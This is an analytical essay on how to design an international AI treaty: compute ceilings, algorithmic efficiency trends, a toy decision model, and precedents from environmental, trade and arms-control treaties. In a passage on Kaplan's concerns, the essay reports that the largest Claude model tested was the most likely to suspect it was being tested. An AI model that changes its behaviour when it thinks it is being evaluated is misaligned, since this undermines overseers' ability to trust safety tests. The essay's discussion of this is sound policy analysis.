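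Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, with mandatory audits of the model and of the company's information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Several countries already have these institutes, so governments would not have to create a new organisation first, but most began as research and testing bodies and would need new legal powers to stop a company's work. Scholefield and colleagues want binding rules because many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and because competition between states could lead them to neglect safety.

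Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found that proposed treaties generally set lower compute thresholds than legislation does. The table shows some of their examples, including a treaty blueprint by Tolga Bilge, and adds the draft by Scher and colleagues. All figures are in FLOP.

| Text | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹: regulation | 10²⁴: prohibition |
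| Scher and colleagues | 10²²: advance reporting | 10²⁴: prohibition |
| Bilge's blueprint | 10²³: joint laboratory only | 2.5 × 10²⁵: prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵: extra safety duties | None |
| President Biden's 2023 order, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶: reporting | None |

A conditional treaty depends less on the exact threshold and more on the quality of the tests, because crossing the threshold triggers an audit and not a ban. Small changes in a prompt's wording can considerably change a model's results, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

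It therefore matters whether a model must be proved dangerous or its developers must prove it safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, wants tests clear enough to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to produce positive evidence of safety. If a test is inconclusive, training continues under Righetti's approach but stops under Miotti and Wasil's. With today's tests, this choice could matter more than where the threshold is set.

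### Limits now, exit conditions later

The main proposal found from 2026, by Finke, keeps two stages but reverses their order. Finke considers it too risky to leave limits for later, as the Vienna Convention did, because AI is developing exponentially, whereas ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear. A ceiling on training compute would apply from the start, and governments would then work out when they could safely raise it.

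A new organisation would have up to five years to propose conditions for relaxing the ceiling. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The organisation could not impose them, because governments differ in how much they fear AI and some might find them too lax or too strict. If the parties had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

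The conditions for relaxing a ceiling would be hard to write. Scher and colleagues, whose draft Finke uses as a starting point, would require a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and an internationally monitored development project. Each is open to dispute, and more precise tests can mislead. In one study that Finke describes, testers with good incentives spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. In an open challenge that followed, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Governments that had relaxed a ceiling after the first result would have acted too early.

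In a staged treaty, a government that opposes limits gets its way if the parties deadlock over the protocol. Finke's proposal reverses the order, so the same government would be bound for five years unless it withdrew. After that, it could refuse an extension and let the ceiling lapse. Developers who expected this could spend the last years preparing for a much larger training run. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of parties approve the next phase if unanimity looks unlikely, though governments outside the group might object during the treaty negotiations.

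The proposal also assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign, and that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments without that fear would probably refuse to sign, so a framework convention would probably attract only those that hardly needed it to persuade them. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to share the doubt. According to Finke, at the World Economic Forum in 2026 they favoured slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible.

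### The same argument about nanotechnology

Lawyers and campaigners had a similar debate about nanotechnology, which uses materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. Abbott and colleagues first proposed a framework convention for it in 2006. They argued that the technology was changing quickly and that regulators had too little data to set exposure limits or restrict particular products. A convention would organise research through a scientific committee, give industry and campaign groups a role, and provide a way to respond when problems appeared. Abbott and colleagues also expected agreement to be easier than on climate change, because companies had few established practices to give up and governments did not have to divide responsibility for past damage.

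A law journal reprinted the proposal in 2008 with three replies. In one of them, *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, Blackwelder (2008) wanted an immediate moratorium on nanoparticles in consumer products, in the United States and worldwide. Blackwelder was president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, which objected that more than 600 products, including some foods, already contained the particles. Without labels, researchers could not compare exposed and unexposed people. Blackwelder thought negotiating a treaty could take too long, and blamed the climate treaties for the loss of "a crucial decade and a half".

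Rejeski (2008), who directed a research project on nanotechnology, doubted in a reply that governments would agree on much. Representatives of 25 countries and the EU had first met in 2004 to discuss developing nanotechnology responsibly, but four years later they had no binding code. Many governments saw the technology as a race for markets and prestige, which made any regulation harder. Rejeski thought a deal between the EU and the United States, companies' dislike of conflicting national rules, or a serious accident might change this.

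The third reply came from a lawyer who advised on chemical regulation. Bergeson (2008), in *Regulation, Governance, and Nanotechnology*, liked the idea of a convention but questioned the timing. Committees at the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization were already sharing research and developing common standards. Bergeson feared that a divisive treaty negotiation would take people and money away from this work.

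Governments adopted neither the convention nor a general moratorium. Abbott, Marchant and Corley (2012), in *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, describe modest steps under existing laws, such as American reporting rules for carbon nanotubes and European labelling rules for cosmetics. They also reviewed eleven non-binding schemes run by public bodies, private groups or both. Many contained only shallow commitments, and none had significant monitoring or strong incentives to comply. A year later, Marchant and Abbott's *International harmonization of nanotechnology governance through "soft law" approaches* again found that non-binding rules were especially common. By then, two of the three people who had proposed the convention were studying how to make such rules work better.

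Governments tried neither a convention nor a moratorium, so the episode cannot show which would have been better. It is evidence, though, against the assumption that states will readily join a first treaty if it requires little of them. Part of the difficulty was specific to nanotechnology, which covers so many materials and uses that regulators had not agreed on a definition. A ceiling on training compute would be easier to define. But the other advantage that Abbott and colleagues saw in acting early is gone for AI, because its leading developers now have large businesses to protect.

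## Would staging delay binding AI limits too long?

Supporters of limits-first treaties rest their case mostly on time. Their objection to staging has four premises:

1. Protocols take years to negotiate and ratify.
2. AI capabilities change within months.
3. Some harms from AI, and some lost opportunities to regulate it, cannot be reversed.
4. A limits-first treaty would bind sooner.

If all four are true, governments that begin with a framework convention will probably adopt binding limits too late. Villalobos and Maas favour a convention, but they doubt that the world can safely start with unspecific obligations, because AI's risks may be more immediate than those of climate change, or harder to repair.

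The claim about protocols is easier to support than the rest of the argument. The five staged conventions took a median of about eleven years to produce a protocol in force, and even the ozone treaties took almost four.

### How fast AI is changing

A ceiling on training compute works only while developers need a lot of compute to build dangerous systems. Better algorithms and data reduce the amount they need, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and on the quality of the training methods, b:

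C = k × ln(F) + b

Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. b rose by about 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

This figure is very uncertain. Across the three families, the estimates range from no reduction to a fiftyfold one, and a different definition of the frontier gives a central estimate of ninefold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an earlier estimate of threefold. Ho and colleagues also found that frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and that about 0.3 units of this gain would continue if training compute stopped growing. On those central estimates, a fixed ceiling on training compute would prevent slightly less than half of each year's progress.

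Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published further data the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan thinks that algorithms have driven most recent gains and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also use it to run experiments and generate data.

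Models now improve noticeably from one COP to the next. On Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks, Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026, and by November an unreleased model had reached 186.3. That gain is slightly larger than the gap on the same index between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, would object to this comparison. Lewis argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can say whether ten points in 2026 are as large an improvement as ten points in 2024. Different measures also disagree. The research organisation METR found that since early 2026 the rate at which OpenAI's models improved at predicting text had been 4 to 10 times what it was before, but that improvement in their benchmark scores had not sped up as much.

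Forecasts differ mainly over whether progress will accelerate. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and predicted that AI will then be able to do tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive and note that slower growth in compute could make it too high. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

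Some evidence suggests that AI progress is already accelerating. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public version of the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but puts the share below half because the company would also have given its researchers more compute.

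The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more sceptical reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). On this account, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then continued at a steady rate, which looks more like Anthropic making the same improvement later than like AI accelerating its own development.

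The sceptics may well be right to doubt further acceleration, but this only slightly strengthens the case for staging. Steady progress at the new speed would still transform the technology during the four to eleven years a protocol might take.

### What a fixed ceiling would permit

Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling on training compute and never changes it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, after three years a developer at the ceiling can achieve what would at first have taken 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times that much compute. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. It also shows how long it would take before developers under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in two of the limits-first drafts, could build models that originally needed 10²⁶ FLOP.

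| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective compute under the ceiling after three years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what 10²⁶ did |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 216 times | 2.6 years |
| Ninefold | 729 times | 2.1 years |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and the true multiple under a ceiling might be lower because many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains do not depend on scale because they lacked the data to test this.

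The calculation shows why delay is harmful, but also that a limits-first treaty with a fixed number would be badly out of date within three years. Annual revision might not be enough. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler's recommendation to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. Even the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, with its two six-month waits, needs about a year, and a compute ceiling would weaken by a factor of six in that time at the central estimate.

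### Which losses would be permanent

Delay also makes a ceiling harder to enforce. If governments adopted one four years later and wanted it to stop the same systems, they would have to set it about 1,300 times lower, again assuming that the computation needed to train those systems falls sixfold each year. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would become about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Inspectors would have to watch many more organisations, including some with ordinary computing facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) draws the same conclusion from a lower estimate of threefold a year, and adds that the computation chips deliver per dollar grows about 1.3-fold each year. An agreement has to monitor a large amount of compute from the start or keep extending its monitoring.

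Anthropic's disclosure led some people to ask whether the opportunity had already passed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Plan A, a proposal to make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that governments monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another user inferred that secret projects would be easier and that any pause would have to be shorter.

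A third user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. McCandlish's statement covers most but not all of this year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10²⁶, which is still a very large training run. If the guess is right, governments could still restrict models at that level by monitoring relatively few sites.

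Some losses would be permanent. Once a developer has released a model for download, nobody can recall every copy, and no later protocol could undo a catastrophe. But political opportunities can return. A serious AI accident might make governments more willing to accept limits, as happened with ozone-depleting chemicals after scientists proved what caused the ozone hole. The third premise is therefore true of some harms but doubtful as a general claim about the chance to regulate.

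### Would a limits-first treaty bind sooner?

Staging would delay binding AI limits too long if the leading countries agreed to such limits. Single treaties that the main powers wanted have taken five to seven years from the start of talks, but others have taken two decades or never entered into force.

Some of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues review think that no new AI treaty is feasible soon, because the United States and China are competing and because negotiation and ratification are slow. They would rather strengthen the existing network of voluntary codes, standards and institutions. Others suggest starting with a treaty between two states. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, gives priority to the United States and China, followed by the EU. A treaty between the United States and China could cover most frontier development with few negotiators, so it is the most plausible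 way to get limits quickly. But both governments would have to agree to limits, and they have the most to lose from them.

The objection therefore depends on a faster route to binding limits, which may not exist. Whether to accept the delay depends on how much staging raises the chance of getting limits, and on how quickly the opportunity to impose useful ones is disappearing.

### A simple model of the choice

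The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a route to binding limits succeeds with probability p, covers a share c of the risk and takes T years. Suppose also that the chance to impose useful limits disappears at a rate of λ a year, so the probability that it still exists after T years is e^(−λT). The value of the route is then:

p × c × e^(−λT)

Staging is the better choice if its p × c is more than e^(λ × extra years) times that of the limits-first route, where "extra years" is how much longer staging takes. The next table gives this multiple for a four-year delay.

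It also gives an example with invented numbers. The limits-first treaty has a 20% chance of success, covers 80% of the risk and takes six years. The staged route has a 40% chance, covers 60% and takes ten years. Multiplying the chance of success by the share of risk covered (p × c) gives 0.24 for the staged route, 1.5 times the limits-first treaty's 0.16.

| λ | Time in which half the chance disappears | Factor staging needs | Value of staging | Value of limits-first |
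|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | 1.08 | 0.197 | 0.142 |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 1.49 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 3.32 | 0.012 | 0.026 |

At the lowest λ, staging justifies the delay if its p × c is only slightly higher than the other route's. At the highest λ, its p × c must be more than three times as high, and both routes achieve very little because they take so long. If staging doubled p × c, it would be preferable for any λ below about 0.17.

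A staged route requires both a convention and a protocol, so its p is the chance of a convention multiplied by the chance that a protocol follows. The 40% in the example could come from an 80% chance of a convention and a 50% chance of a protocol after it. Support from the United States and China would raise p for either route, while a demanding ratification threshold or a hostile Senate would lower it.

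The share of risk covered, c, depends on which states join and whether the treaty limits the right thing. It also shrinks over time if parties cannot lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. Negotiators can reduce T by working on the protocol alongside the convention. Governments may need years to set up inspections under any treaty, and if the limits-first route also has to wait for inspectors, staging adds fewer years.

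Nobody has measured λ, and it is probably the main source of disagreement. The sixfold estimate is not a measure of λ, because cheaper training makes limits harder to enforce but not necessarily useless. People who expect AI to speed up its own development should choose a high rate. Those persuaded by nostalgebraist could choose a lower one, although cheap hardware and downloadable models would still raise it.

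The model assumes that the chance disappears at a constant rate, but it might last for years and then vanish with one breakthrough, or return after an accident. The model also treats p and λ as independent, although governments that saw the danger growing quickly might become more willing to agree. It leaves out anything a convention achieves before its protocol, as well as the benefits people would lose if a limit proved unnecessary. Governments could also attempt a limits-first treaty and fall back on a convention if the talks failed, which would make the choice less stark.

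### The danger of limiting the wrong thing

Villalobos and Maas defend delay partly with the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily change how a technology develops early on, but they don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, the technology is hard to change. Villalobos and Maas also warn that a rushed treaty could lock in poor rules for decades, since states rarely manage to amend multilateral treaties.

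Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, identify frontier models by the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as President Biden's revoked order. A treaty with that threshold would have missed most of this year's Claude models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, though McCandlish thinks laws should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would presumably still cover these models, so the early limits-first drafts have held up better than the laws.

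Experts do not agree on what should replace compute. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan thinks loss is useful for research but has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). A limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make the loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss.

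Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, the larger models misbehaved less. This evidence is preliminary, as Kaplan concedes, because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

Another option is to restrict the compute that companies use to improve AI in any way, including through experiments. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a definition that deliberately counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. Tadepalli's argument also supports restricting research compute. In its formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so halving a company's research compute would slow its progress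 by about 27% if labour stayed the same. A ceiling on single training runs would not affect most of that research.

These disagreements are a good reason not to write one number into a treaty that is hard to amend, but a weaker reason to postpone all limits. Waiting also runs into the Collingridge dilemma, because a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes established. An imperfect ceiling may cover part of the risk while governments look for a better measure.

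### What governments can do while they wait

A framework convention could use the years before a protocol to build up reporting and inspection. Companies have begun some of this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. A convention could make such measures compulsory and extend them to developers in China and elsewhere.

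Voluntary access has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the company wanted to protect information that could help competitors. A treaty inspectorate would face the same problem, and it would be harder to solve because some of those competitors would be in rival states. General reporting duties would not solve it, so the convention would need specific rights of access to be of much use here.

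However, there is a case for starting inspections early. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Inspectors who began only when a protocol entered into force would have no earlier results for comparison.

National laws can take effect sooner than either kind of treaty, because a legislature does not have to wait for other countries to ratify. The California and New York laws and the EU's AI Act already impose safety duties on developers above their thresholds, although none sets a ceiling on training. The prospect of domestic rules can also make companies more willing to accept a treaty, as it did with CFCs. National laws make waiting for a treaty less harmful under either design, although a country that leads in AI may refuse to act alone.

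The strongest objection to staging is that a convention may reduce the pressure for binding limits. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that some governments treat minimum duties as all they need to do and that a convention can create the kind of empty institution Dimitrov describes.

Even a moderate effect of this kind could reverse the comparison. If the convention in the example lowered the chance of a later protocol from 50% to 30%, the staged route's p × c would fall from 0.24 to 0.144, below the limits-first treaty's 0.16. Staging would then do worse at every value of λ, even before counting any harm from delay.

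Past treaties give no reliable estimate of this effect. The climate convention's vague duties seem to have reduced the pressure for binding limits, whereas the Vienna Convention did not prevent early limits on CFCs. But the ozone negotiators also faced the American deadline for domestic regulation, which signing the convention did not remove. Negotiators of an AI convention would face no such deadline unless governments had created one beforehand.

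## Can the design be changed so that the first treaty already binds?

Negotiators can write a deadline for the protocol into the convention. They can also include some specific duties in it, adopt protocols at the same time, freeze a risky activity in the meantime, or start applying the text before it is in force. Governments have tried all of these in other treaties. Most worked best on issues on which governments largely agreed.

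### Specific duties in the first text

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is the usual model of a hybrid convention. Governments adopted it in March 1989, after scandals over toxic waste that European companies had shipped to poorer countries, and it entered into force in May 1992. Before waste leaves, the exporting state must notify the importing state and any transit state, and wait for their written consent. If the shipment cannot go ahead as agreed, the exporting state must ensure that the waste is returned. Parties must also treat illegal shipments as crimes.

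These duties took effect three years after adoption, without any protocol. Negotiators could agree on them because they had put off two harder questions, a ban on exports to poorer countries and liability for damage. The ban entered into force only in December 2019, and the 1999 protocol on liability has never entered into force. Extending the original duty was much easier, because the parties could do it by changing an annex. In May 2019 they agreed to bring most mixed plastic waste under the consent rule, and the change took effect in January 2021.

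The rule may not have reduced the trade. *Waste of Effort?*, a 2014 study by Kellenberg and Levinson, compared waste shipments between countries before and after they ratified and found almost no evidence of a fall. This does not prove the rule failed, since a government may consent to any waste it can handle, but it shows that a duty can be specific and binding for decades without restricting much.

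For AI, Villalobos and Maas would put some prohibitions in the first treaty, such as bans on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, may be misaligned, or could easily be misused. They see growing agreement among governments on such red lines, which seems optimistic. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban worded that broadly would cover existing products. A duty to report large training runs is more realistic, as is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Villalobos and Maas also want an institution to verify compliance from the start. In case governments won't accept a full verification system, Villalobos and Maas suggest basic checks that the conference of the parties (COP) could expand without a protocol.

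### Protocols adopted with the convention

Nikogosian notes that protocols take time unless states negotiate them at the same time as the convention. Mediterranean governments did this at Barcelona in February 1976, when they opened two protocols for signature with the convention, one on dumping from ships and aircraft and one on oil spills and other emergencies. Under the *1976 Convention for the Protection of the Mediterranean Sea Against Pollution* (Centre for International Law, 1976), a state could join the convention only if it also joined at least one protocol. The convention took effect together with the first protocol, which needed six ratifications. A party that left its last protocol automatically left the convention too, so no government could remain a party without accepting some specific duties.

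According to Raftopoulos (2011), the dumping protocol entered into force on 12 February 1978, almost exactly two years after its adoption. It banned the dumping of some substances and required permits for others. None of the staged conventions produced binding limits that quickly.

However, the two protocols were on easy subjects. In *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, Kütting calls the choice of subjects arbitrary because global shipping treaties already covered much of what the protocols did, although some Mediterranean states had not joined those treaties. Neither protocol dealt with the oil that tankers routinely discharged, even though oil was the planners' main concern.

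Protocols on harder subjects took longer. Governments adopted a protocol on pollution from land in May 1980, and it entered into force in June 1983, according to ECOLEX's *Protocol for the Protection of the Mediterranean Sea against Pollution* (1980). It set no emission limits and provided only that parties would gradually adopt guidelines on them. The protocol on offshore oil and gas took nearly ten years to negotiate, with the oil industry heavily involved. Governments adopted it in 1994, and it entered into force in 2011, according to UNEP.

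A rule that every party must join at least one protocol lets governments choose the least demanding one. If an AI convention opened with one protocol on access to AI tools and another on frontier training, most countries would probably choose the one on access. To prevent this, the convention would have to specify which parties must join which protocol. It could, for example, require any party with more than a set amount of computing capacity on its territory to join the protocol on training.

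### The UN tax convention

Governments are now trying the same method at the UN, where the General Assembly has asked a committee to draft a framework convention on international tax cooperation together with two early protocols. One protocol concerns taxes on cross-border services, including digital ones, and the other concerns tax disputes. The committee has to meet at least three times a year from 2025 to 2027 and finish in time for the first quarter of the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–19 November 2025* (2025).

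The work is roughly on schedule. In New York in August 2026, delegates negotiated from complete drafts of all three treaties for the first time. The committee published a revised draft of the convention on 16 November, which still left several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. As of early December, delegates are in Nairobi for the sixth of nine sessions, which ends on the 10th. The last three will follow in 2027 (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*).

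Drafting the tax convention and its protocols together has not made governments agree. The United States left the talks in February 2025 and said it would oppose the result, according to PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026). Many European governments want a general convention that leaves existing tax treaties alone, and they want the right to opt out of parts of the services protocol. The African Group, representing 54 countries, wants core rules that apply to every country that joins. The protocol on disputes has caused less disagreement, because most governments accept that tax authorities should first try to settle a case between themselves.

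Delegates also use the protocols as a reason to keep the convention vague. In August, Norway and the United Arab Emirates asked to keep the article on harmful tax practices general and leave any operational detail to protocols, according to the Tax Justice Network's *Fifth Session Summary Report* (2026). Belgium and Czechia made the same request about disputes. On mutual assistance between tax authorities, Germany and Switzerland worried that operational wording in the convention would weaken their freedom to stay out of later protocols. Delegates treat the protocols as optional, so the convention apparently won't copy Barcelona's rule.

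The voting rule has led some European delegations to ask for more opt-outs. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that they did so after the official leading the work on the services protocol told delegates that a majority would decide if they could not reach consensus. The United States and China would probably also ask for more opt-outs if other countries could outvote them on the text of an AI protocol.

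### Deadlines for later protocols

A convention can also oblige its parties to negotiate particular protocols by particular dates. Villalobos and Maas propose an open list of such protocols, so that the COP has an agenda from its first meeting and governments can add subjects nobody foresaw. But this duty would not guarantee a protocol. In 1931 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, advised that an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach agreement. A government that takes part in good faith and still rejects the final draft has complied.

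Deadlines are more effective for starting talks than for finishing them. The treaties that founded the WTO required its members to open new negotiations on services by the beginning of 2000. Members did so on time, then merged the talks into a wider round that they meant to finish by January 2005 but never completed. Climate negotiators met the deadlines they had set in Berlin and Durban but missed the one for Copenhagen. The biosafety rules on liability came more than two years late, and the Pandemic Agreement's annex has missed its first deadline.

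Missing a deadline usually has few consequences for a government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries had to destroy their stockpiles by April 2007, or by April 2012 if the other parties granted the longest extension. Russia and the United States missed even the later date. The other parties let them continue with extra reporting, and Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. This leniency worked because both governments still intended to finish. A government that did not want a compute ceiling could use the same leniency to delay.

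WTO members chose a harsher penalty in their 2022 agreement on fishing subsidies. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing and for catching overfished stocks, and leaves broader rules for later. If members have not adopted those rules by September 2029, four years after the agreement entered into force, the whole agreement ends unless they decide otherwise. In an AI treaty, this penalty would help opponents of a ceiling, because by stalling they could also get rid of the reporting duty. Supporters of limits would need a default that becomes stricter when the deadline passes.

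### A temporary freeze

A freeze holds an activity at its present level, or stops it, while governments negotiate. They can agree to one without settling the final limit. In late 1958 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they discussed a ban. The pause was voluntary, and the Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a large series of tests. A partial ban followed in 1963.

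The Interim Agreement of 1972 was legally binding. It froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years while the two countries negotiated a permanent treaty. Both continued to observe the limits after the agreement expired in 1977, but the treaty they signed in 1979 never entered into force. The agreement did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added thousands. A freeze on the size of training runs would have a similar gap, because developers could still improve their algorithms.

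The whaling moratorium shows how much a treaty's effect depends on which rule applies when its members can't agree. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season, and promised to review the decision by 1990. Changing the limits takes a three-quarters majority, which whaling countries have never had, so the moratorium is still in force. Norway lodged an objection and continued whaling, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

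An AI freeze that lasted until the parties agreed otherwise would favour supporters of limits, whereas one with an expiry date would favour their opponents. Finke chose a fixed period partly because nobody can dispute when it ends. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty.

Negotiators would also have to choose a baseline. If no country could exceed the largest training run in the world so far, China could catch up while the United States could not train anything larger. If each country had to stay at its own current maximum, the treaty would preserve the American lead. The United States has an obvious reason to reject the first version, and China the second. Inspectors would have to verify the starting figures under either.

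### Applying the treaty before it is in force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it separately. The treaty's duties are binding in the meantime, but a state can normally end its own duties by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

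Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from January 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995. They could keep some older laws that conflicted with it. The agreement never formally entered into force, yet it was the main set of rules for world trade during that period.

Russia's experience may have made governments more careful about applying treaties provisionally. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally until 2009 without ratifying it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaches during that time. Russia argued that its own law did not allow it to apply the relevant part of the treaty provisionally, but it eventually lost in the Dutch courts.

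Provisional application would suit a reporting duty better than a ban. Officials can often collect information under powers they already have, whereas stopping a private company from training a model usually requires a new law. An American president could probably apply provisionally only those parts of an AI treaty that existing law supported. The United States provisionally applied the 1994 agreement on seabed mining, but lost its provisional seat in the seabed authority in 1998 because it had not ratified the agreement.

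### Who has to ratify

Negotiators can make a treaty take effect quickly by requiring few ratifications, but the countries that matter may then be missing. They can instead name the countries that must ratify before it takes effect. The partial test ban of 1963 needed only the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, and entered into force about two months after they signed it. The NPT needed the same three and forty others, and took 20 months. These three governments had largely written both treaties. Naming reluctant countries, by contrast, gives each of them a veto, as it did with the comprehensive test ban. Kyoto's emissions threshold had much the same effect.

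Latin American governments found a partial solution in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from their region. The treaty was to take effect only after every state in the region had ratified it and outside powers had given guarantees, but any state could waive these conditions for itself. Most did, and the treaty entered into force among them in 1969. Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver and were not bound until 1994.

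An AI convention's general duties could take effect after ten ratifications, while a compute protocol would take effect only once the United States and China had ratified it, unless a country chose to be bound without them. An early draft of the UN tax convention (UN DESA, 2025) would allow this kind of arrangement by letting each protocol set its own conditions for taking effect.

### Benefits reserved for parties

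Trade rules can penalize countries for staying outside a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions are the best-known example. The Basel Convention also prohibits trade in hazardous waste with non-parties, except under separate agreements that protect the environment comparably well. The United States signed the convention in 1990 but never ratified it, and still trades waste with other rich countries under such agreements. The exception therefore removed much of the pressure on the United States, the most important outsider, to join.

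The Chemical Weapons Convention put more pressure on the United States. Its parties would stop trading certain industrial chemicals with non-parties three years after it entered into force, and American manufacturers warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect. The industry's support surely helped, although senators also had security reasons for approving it.

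Villalobos and Maas suggest that parties to an AI convention could make access to their markets depend on risk-management standards. Parties could also reserve some of AI's benefits for countries that comply, much as the NPT offers help with civilian nuclear power. Villalobos and Maas think the market rules could also influence companies in countries that haven't joined, because many firms outside the EU follow EU rules so they can sell there.

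The most valuable benefit would probably be access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, which only a few countries supply. Restricting these to parties could persuade most governments to join. But it would do less to persuade the United States, because the other suppliers would have to be willing to cut off an ally that designs most of the leading chips. China would have more to gain, since American export controls limit what it can buy. However, the United States imposed those controls to slow a rival, and might not give them up in exchange for China's signature.

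### A worked example

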